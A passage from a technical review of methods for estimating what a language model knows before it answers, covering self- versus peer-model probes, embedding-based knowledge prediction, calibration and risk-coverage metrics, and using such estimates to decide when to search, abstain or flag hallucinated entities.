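Matching the averages can make the predicted failure rate wrong without changing AUROC, which only measures ranking. Llama 3 8B got 66% of the PopQA questions wrong and Qwen2 1.5B got 86% wrong. If the average features are the same for both, a linear classifier will give both the same average score, and so predict similar failure rates. The adapted probe may therefore rank Qwen2's questions correctly but greatly underestimate how often it fails. Correcting the predicted rate would take some marked answers,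 as with KEEN's transfer to biographies.

### Predicting one model from another's hidden states

*Masked by Consensus* tests whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own success that other models' hidden states lack. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states (a self-probe) and others on the hidden states of the other two (peer probes). The probes for Llama, for instance, all learned to predict whether Llama's answers were right, so the peer probes needed no mapping between the models' hidden-state spaces.

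The factual questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions often combine several facts. The models had to answer them in at most 32 tokens and without supporting documents. The math problems came from MATH and GSM1K, and the models could reason at length to solve them. The probes read the last token of the question at every fifth layer, and the main results are averages over those layers.

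On the full test sets, peer probes did about as well as self-probes on math questions, and on factual questions for two of the three models. Gemma's hidden states were slightly better than the other models' for predicting Gemma, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may be more informative in general.

The researchers suspected that this result was misleading, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. The scores below, invented to show why that matters, are for three predictors of whether model A will be right.

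| Question | Model A | Model B | Self-probe (A's states) | Peer probe (B's states) | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The self-probe ranks both of A's right answers above both of its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. The peer probe gets one of the four comparisons wrong, so its AUROC is 0.75. If there were four questions like the first and four like the second, along with questions 3 and 4, the models would agree on 80% of the ten. The peer probe would then get only one of 25 comparisons wrong, and its AUROC would rise to 0.96. That is almost as good as the self-probe's, even though on questions 3 and 4 alone the self-probe scores 1 and the peer probe scores 0.

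### Testing only where the models disagree

The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions, because a peer probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of its own model's result.

On factual questions, the self-probe won in all nine combinations of model and dataset, whether the probes were linear or not. *Masked by Consensus* gives the advantage as about 5%, but this isn't 5 points of AUROC. It is the share of the peer probe's remaining gap that the self-probe closes:

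(self − peer) / (1 − peer).

In a version of the test with a fourth model, the gains in AUROC were 0.015 to 0.034, or 3.2–6.8% of the remaining gap. These figures imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57. Low scores are expected because the test removes most questions that are easy or hard for all the models. Still, a probe this close to guessing would be of little practical use for deciding which of two models to trust.

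The test also exaggerates how much a model's own hidden states add. In the example, the text-only predictor scores 0.5 on questions 3 and 4, while the peer probe scores 0 because B's own signal gives the wrong prediction on every question where the models disagree. Half of the gap between the self-probe and the peer probe is therefore a penalty on the peer probe. The researchers argue that harder questions can't explain the self-probe's advantage, because peer probes lost more than self-probes did, but this penalty would produce the same pattern. The penalty doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because it wouldn't exist if the models had no private signals. A text encoder that answers no questions would be a fairer comparison on the same subset.

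The advantage is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive about 25–40% of the way through the network, and is largest in the later layers. Comparing the best layers instead of averages gave gains of 0.03 to 0.08 on factual questions. The growth with depth fits the account in which models use their early layers to retrieve stored information, since that information is where models would differ.

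In math, peer probes matched or beat self-probes even where the models disagreed, and no depth showed a consistent advantage. The researchers suggest that a problem's structure determines how hard it is, and that any model can detect this from the text. The GSM1K results are noisy because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

The fourth model was Qwen3 32B. Its self-probe had no advantage on the full factual test sets. On disagreements, it had statistically significant advantages of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka. Its hidden states also provided a stronger baseline for the three smaller models. The smaller models kept a positive advantage in all nine factual combinations, but it was significant in only seven.

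Another experiment helps explain why the models agree so often. The researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses …", and trained probes on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. The probes kept 54% of their advantage over guessing on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Much of the signal seems to be the model's familiarity with the things a question mentions, and models trained on similar text will tend to be familiar with the same things.

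### Evidence that models have no special access

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) compared self-prediction with prediction by another model. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes the results as mixed but generally positive.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama's average score on MMLU is 78.3%, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. Since both predictors barely differ from this baseline, comparing them can't show much about whether Llama has private information about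 its own success. The test questions were also an ordinary sample, so shared difficulty could hide a private signal, as it did in *Masked by Consensus*.

When the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen's predictions about both models were more accurate than Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers.

Their most useful result is a single predictor for many models. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on records of eight models' right and wrong answers, giving it the question, the model's name and the answer. Its AUROC was 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B, while predictors trained on only one of those models scored 0.857 and 0.811. Without training on Qwen3 32B's answers, it also gave better calibrated probabilities for that model than the model's own confidence did. It carried over less well to new datasets. Because the predictor reads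 the answer, it can check that answer against its own knowledge, which an estimate made beforehand can't do.

Asking models about themselves in words gives similar results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' predictions about their own behavior matched a given model's behavior better than its own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). This tests what models report, not what their hidden states contain, so it doesn't rule out a private signal that they fail to report.

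Both sides could be right. For a typical mix of questions, a shared predictor may be as accurate as a private one and easier to maintain. The private signal matters for the roughly one-fifth of factual questions on which similar models differ, but the evidence so far suggests that it is weak on those questions.

### Predicting knowledge without running the model

Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, don't use the target model's hidden states, so their method also works on closed models such as GPT-4o. They asked each model whether true statements from two databases, DBpedia and YAGO, were true or false. They then trained a linear layer on text embeddings of the statements to predict which ones the model would judge correctly. After training, a prediction for a new fact requires only the fact's embedding,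 which takes much less computation than KEEN's single pass through the model.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of predictor on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of six text encoders in each case.

| Model predicted | DBpedia, best encoder | DBpedia, Llama's states | YAGO, best encoder | YAGO, Llama's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
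| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The first row is the most striking, because a text encoder predicted Llama's verdicts better than Llama's own hidden states did. Picking the best of six encoders favors the encoders, and the samples were small (about 700 facts from DBpedia and 1,100 from YAGO), but a gap of 0.20 on DBpedia is hard to dismiss. Some of these encoders started out as language models, so they probably contain a good deal of world knowledge, unlike the tiny sentence encoder that Seo and colleagues used as a control.

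Sharma and colleagues emphasize accuracies of around 90%, which are less informative than AUROCs. For GPT-4o mini on DBpedia, three encoders with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.73 and 0.82 all have an accuracy of 90.42%. That would happen if all three assigned one label to every fact.

The method failed on Llama 3.3 70B, whose true-or-false answers about the facts were close to random. A model of that size probably knows many of the facts, so the true-or-false format may be the cause. Sharma and colleagues also predicted which claims in model-written biographies were correct, and the best encoders scored 0.80 to 0.90. But in that test the encoder receives the finished claim, so it could be predicting whether the claim is true regardless of what the model knows.

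### Models and questions not yet tested

Probes need access to hidden states, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The main exceptions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are much less capable than the closed models of late 2026. The models mostly answered the factual questions without long reasoning. Since reasoning improves recall, it could change which questions two models disagree on, and perhaps how much a probe can read from the hidden state at the end of the question.

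None of the cross-model studies predicts per-entity accuracy from a name alone. Researchers could easily adapt the disagreement test to do this by picking entities that one model knows much better than another, such as a politician about whom Pythia answers most questions correctly and Llama 2 almost none, and checking whether each model's own estimate reflects the difference. Gottesman and Geva have already measured several models on the same entities, so a first attempt would need few new labels. Five questions per entity would be too few, however, because the difference between two noisy scores can be noisier than either score, so many apparent disagreements would be due to chance.

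## Deciding from the estimate when to answer, look up or abstain

A system that has a knowledge estimate for the entity in a question can let the model answer from memory, search for documents first (retrieval), or abstain. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the entity in the question.
2. Run the model once on the name and compute the probe's score.
3. Use a set of marked answers to convert the score into a probability that the answer will be right.
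4. Compare that probability with a threshold based on the cost of a wrong answer and of a search.
5. Answer, search or abstain.

To identify the entities in a question, *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 40,000 examples annotated by GPT-4o mini. The model reached an F1 score of 89.9%, so it still missed or misidentified some entities. Questions that name no entity need another method, such as a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question. If a question names several entities, using the lowest estimate is safer, because one unfamiliar entity can be enough to make the answer wrong.

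The second step can take almost no computation when a question is asked, because developers could compute the estimates in advance for every entity in Wikidata. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, using stored scores based on the model's self-reported knowledge of each entity.

### Setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly from memory, and r the probability that it answers correctly after a search. If a wrong answer costs W, a search costs S and abstaining costs A, the expected costs are

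answer from memory: (1 − p) · W

search first: S + (1 − r) · W

abstain: A

and the system should choose the lowest. Suppose W = 10, S = 1, A = 4 and r = 0.8. Searching costs 3 on average, so the model should answer from memory if p is above 0.7 and search otherwise. If r is only 0.5, searching costs 6, and the model should abstain unless p is above 0.6.

r is most likely to be low for the obscure entities that a system looks up. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that dense retrievers, which match texts by their embeddings, also do worse on rare entities. According to *RPDR* (2026), these retrievers can focus on a common word such as "John" and miss the rest of an unusual name.

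### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions the system lets the model answer, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table ranks ten imaginary entities by their estimates, with one question about each.

| Estimate | Answer | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Right | 10% | 0/1 = 0 |
| 0.85 | Right | 20% | 0/2 = 0 |
| 0.81 | Wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 0.33 |
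| 0.74 | Right | 40% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.66 | Right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.58 | Wrong | 60% | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 0.49 | Right | 70% | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 0.37 | Wrong | 80% | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 0.25 | Wrong | 90% | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 0.12 | Wrong | 100% | 5/10 = 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the model answers four questions and gets one wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises all possible thresholds by averaging the last column. Here it is 0.27, and lower is better. A perfect ranking, with all five right answers first, would score 0.18, and a random one would average 0.50, the error rate when the model answers everything. AURC therefore depends heavily on this error rate and means little unless the two are reported together.

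### Calibration

A threshold based on costs works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the model gets about 70% right among entities with an estimate of 0.7. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the entities into groups with similar estimates and averages the gap between estimate and accuracy, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) · |accuracy in group g − average estimate in group g|.

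In the table, the top five entities have an average estimate of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.8, while the bottom five have 0.36 and 0.2. With these two groups as bins, the ECE is about 0.08.

Platt scaling is a common way to recalibrate a score s. It replaces s with σ(a·s + b), where a and b are fitted to answers marked right or wrong. This corrects estimates that are too high or too low overall, but if a is positive, it doesn't change their ranking and therefore doesn't change the AURC.

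Brzezinka recalibrated a probe's scores in the larger of the two Polish studies from July 2026. The probe had learned to separate real from invented names, so its scores were poor estimates of whether answers would be right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 to 0.64. Recalibration reduced the ECE to between 0.000 and 0.063.

The score's ECE was 0.000 for Qwen3 14B, which was wrong about 98% of the entities. Predicting a 2% chance of success for every entity would give the same ECE, but it would be useless for deciding which questions to answer, because every entity would fall on the same side of any threshold. Brzezinka notes that a low ECE at these error rates doesn't show that the score distinguishes between entities.

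### The probe against methods that read answers

Brzezinka then compared seven methods on the largest model from each of four families, using 240 real and 80 invented names from the Polish dataset. An entity counted as wrong if most of the model's five answers about it failed the strict marking.

The probe, the dispersion measure and the entropy of the model's first-token probabilities all work before the model answers. The other four methods need at least one answer. Semantic entropy groups five answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. It is 0 if all five agree and 0.67 if they split three to two. MIND, EigenTrack and D²HScore analyse the model's hidden states while it writes one answer.

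The table gives the AURC for each. The two bottom rows, and the averages without Gemma-4, are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Bielik 11B | Gemma-4 12B | Qwen3 14B | PLLuM 12B | Average | Without Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.708 | 0.817 |
| MIND | 0.785 | 0.353 | 0.967 | 0.841 | 0.737 | 0.864 |
| EigenTrack | 0.712 | 0.383 | 0.964 | 0.909 | 0.742 | 0.862 |
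| D²HScore | 0.728 | 0.405 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.773 | 0.895 |
| Probe | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Dispersion | 0.719 | 0.771 | 0.916 | 0.852 | 0.815 | 0.829 |
| First-token entropy | 0.722 | 0.745 | 0.985 | 0.886 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Random ranking | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.835 | 0.914 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.549 | 0.234 | 0.896 | 0.724 | 0.601 | 0.723 |

Among the methods that run before the model answers, the probe is the best or tied for best on three models and only 0.007 behind dispersion on Qwen3. But its average of 0.797 is worse than the average of every method that uses the model's answers.

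Most of that gap comes from Gemma-4, the only one of the four models that refuses, because the strict marking often counted its refusals as correct. Many unfamiliar names therefore counted as successes, while familiar names that it answered wrongly counted as errors. A probe that ranks familiar names first puts those errors ahead of those successes, and its AURC on Gemma-4 is 0.712, worse than a random ranking. Methods that read the answers can benefit from the same flaw, because they can tell a refusal from a biography.

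It is unclear how often the marking accepted refusals. The paper gives about 88%, but a footnote gives 327 of 543, or 60%. When Brzezinka removed the refusals, every method had an AURC between 0.83 and 0.93 on Gemma, where a random ranking would score about 0.90, so none was much use.

When Gemma-4 is excluded, the probe is close behind semantic entropy and ahead of the other three answer-based methods, but those three were adapted and may do better as originally designed. The test also favours the probe, because the probe was trained to detect invented names and the published error rates imply that all 80 invented names in the test count as errors. A comparison on real names alone would better test how well the methods estimate knowledge.

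Brzezinka also writes that the probe beats a rule based only on popularity for Bielik 11B, with an AURC of 0.662 against 0.606. But a lower AURC is better, so by those figures the popularity rule did better. The 0.662 also doesn't match the probe's 0.701 in the main results, and no table gives a result for the popularity rule. The numbers may be in the wrong order or come from a different set of names, so it is unclear which method did better.

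Including refusals changes which method does better in other work too. Sadeghi and Becker found that first-token entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than their probe did, with AUROCs of 0.69–0.87 against 0.59–0.71. When they included abstentions, the probe was ahead by 0.09 to 0.37. Comparisons of such methods should report refusals separately from right and wrong answers.

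### What waiting for the answer adds

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, trained the same kind of small network on hidden states from before and after the answer. They measured how often its prediction, "knows" or "doesn't know", matched whether the answer was correct. For Llama 3 8B on questions typed into Google, the match rate was 73.8% before the answer and 75.4% after it. But the model answered only 27.5% of these questions correctly, so always predicting "doesn't know" would have matched 72.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 44% when the model reasoned first, which made for a better test because always predicting "doesn't know" would then have matched only 56% of the time. In that test, waiting until after the answer raised the match rate only slightly, from 65.2% to 67.7%.

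*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. A probe had the advantage of being usable before the model answered, but it added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the agreement between four finished answers and features such as their length and probability.

The time this saves depends on the length of the answers. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether it can answer a question and average the probability of "Yes" over several layers and tokens, without training a probe. On math problems with Qwen2.5 14B, this took 0.3 seconds and reached an AUROC of 0.67. Semantic entropy took 152 seconds and reached 0.60, and the most accurate method that used generated answers took 25 seconds and reached 0.69. The saving would be far smaller for one-word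 answers. Accuracy is also modest without training. On TriviaQA, the method reached 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.80 for the question-end probe described earlier, although the two studies marked answers differently.

### Triggering a search

The oldest rule of this kind uses an entity's popularity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* proposed searching only when the entity's page views fall below a threshold. *When to Retrieve* (2024) repeated the procedure for Llama 2 7B on PopQA and found that the best threshold was 707,000 views, which sent 99.86% of the questions to search. A selective rule avoids few searches when the model knows little.

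Marina and colleagues tested popularity and other outside information with Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Each cell in the table below shows accuracy and the average number of searches per question.

| Rule | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6%, 0 | 63.6%, 0 |
| Always search | 49.6%, 1.00 | 61.0%, 1.00 |
| Page views | 49.8%, 0.92 | 63.2%, 0.15 |
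| Stored knowledge scores | 49.6%, 0.95 | 63.0%, 0.28 |
| Highest token entropy in a first answer | 50.6%, 0.58 | 65.0%, 0.22 |
| Perfect choice | 60.8%, 0.55 | 73.6%, 0.36 |

The page-view rule mostly learned whether searching helps on a given dataset. It searched for nearly everything on Natural Questions and for little on TriviaQA, and was about as accurate as the better fixed policy. The entropy rule did slightly better but needed 1.7 and 1.2 model calls per question instead of one. With 500 questions, differences of about a point may be due to chance. The gap to a perfect choice is much larger, at 9 to 11 points, and no rule closed much of it.

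QuCo-RAG replaces page views with counts from training data. Before the model answers, QuCo-RAG looks up how often the question's entities appear in the 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, and searches if the average is below 1,000. While the model writes, QuCo-RAG also checks each sentence for pairs of entities that never appear near each other in the data. If it finds one, it searches and has the model rewrite the sentence.

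On questions that combine several facts, OLMo 2 7B matched the reference answer exactly 20.1% of the time without searching and 23.7% with one search per question. With the entity check alone, it reached 27.6% with an average of 0.76 searches per question, and with the full system it reached 32.7% with an average of 2.61. Counts from OLMo 2's training data also worked for models whose own training data is undisclosed. GPT-5-chat, for example, rose from 50.1% without searching to 59.7% with the full system.

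The first check resembles a knowledge estimate, but averaging can hide a rare entity. If a question names Napoleon and an officer who appears three times in the data, the average count is far above 1,000, so no search takes place. The study also didn't include a probe on entity names. The competing methods in the study relied mainly on signals from the model as it wrote. For the rarest entities, two of them triggered searches but did no better than a model that never searched.

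For hidden states, the best results come from probes at the end of the whole prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six Qwen and Llama models attempt 900 training tasks without tools and trained a linear probe to predict which tasks the models would fail. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96. They then used the probe's prediction to choose how the model's reply began, either with "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or with a statement that it needs one.

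Using the probe cut tool calls by 38% and added less than a millisecond per task, but it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary cut calls by about 4%. On a separate search benchmark, the probe removed up to 56% of searches without loss of accuracy. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, so they had to be forced into the right output format. The high AUROC may come partly from cues in the questions themselves, because the tasks range from 20 + 20 to trillion-scale arithmetic, and the hard factual questions are about fictional entities. Questions about real but obscure people would be harder to sort.

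Even a perfect estimate of what the model knows wouldn't be enough to decide whether to search, because retrieved passages can make the answer worse. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) found that this happened for over 30% of HotpotQA questions. Predictors based only on the question's words and their statistics in the document collection failed to predict when it would happen. A probe on the model's internal state after the search but before the answer did much better. Using such predictors to choose between an answer with the passages and one without them worked better than always using the passages. A system could therefore use the knowledge estimate to decide whether to search, and a second probe to decide whether to use what it finds.

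### Checking names during a long answer

An estimate for the entity in the question can't cover the names, dates and citations that a long answer adds. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. To label the training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers and mark it as supported or not. A person checked a sample of 50 labels and agreed with 84% of them.

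On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe separated invented from supported entities with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small added weights in the model along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90, though these weights can change what the model writes unless training penalises such changes. The advantage was less consistent for short answers. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored 0.92, while token entropy scored 0.94.

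With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 80 real and 20 invented entities, it would flag about 14 invented ones and 8 real ones. The method also misses many errors that wrongly link two real entities, such as crediting a real actor with a role in a real film they didn't appear in.

Obeso and colleagues also stopped the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and had it say that it didn't know. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions without this check and got under 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider this tradeoff impractical for real use.

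### A checklist of failures

*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) tested 27 uncertainty measures and 8 systems that decide when to search. On questions from a new dataset, the accuracy of the final answers barely changed, but the methods became much worse at estimating what the model knew. Searches can hide bad estimates by correcting the answers, so developers need to check the estimates separately from the accuracy of the answers.

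False beliefs about famous entities, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, are the hardest to catch. QuCo-RAG checks for names that never appear together, but even this check would miss the Obama claim, because "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of topics shifts | Estimates run too high or too low for one type of entity or relation, even if overall accuracy looks normal | Mark a sample of answers made without a search, and compare estimates with accuracy by topic |
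| The prompt template changes | Scores for the same names move although the model is the same | Rescore a fixed list of names after every change, and retrain the probe if their order changes |
| Developers fine-tune the model | Accuracy falls or rises while the estimates stay put | Collect new marked answers and refit the probe before using it again |
| The name is ambiguous | The estimate is high, but the answers describe a better-known person with the same or a similar name | Add an identifying detail, such as a profession, and see whether the answer changes |
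| The model holds a false belief about a famous entity | The estimate is high and repeated answers agree, but an outside source contradicts them | Check a random sample of high-scoring answers, and always search when an error would be costly |
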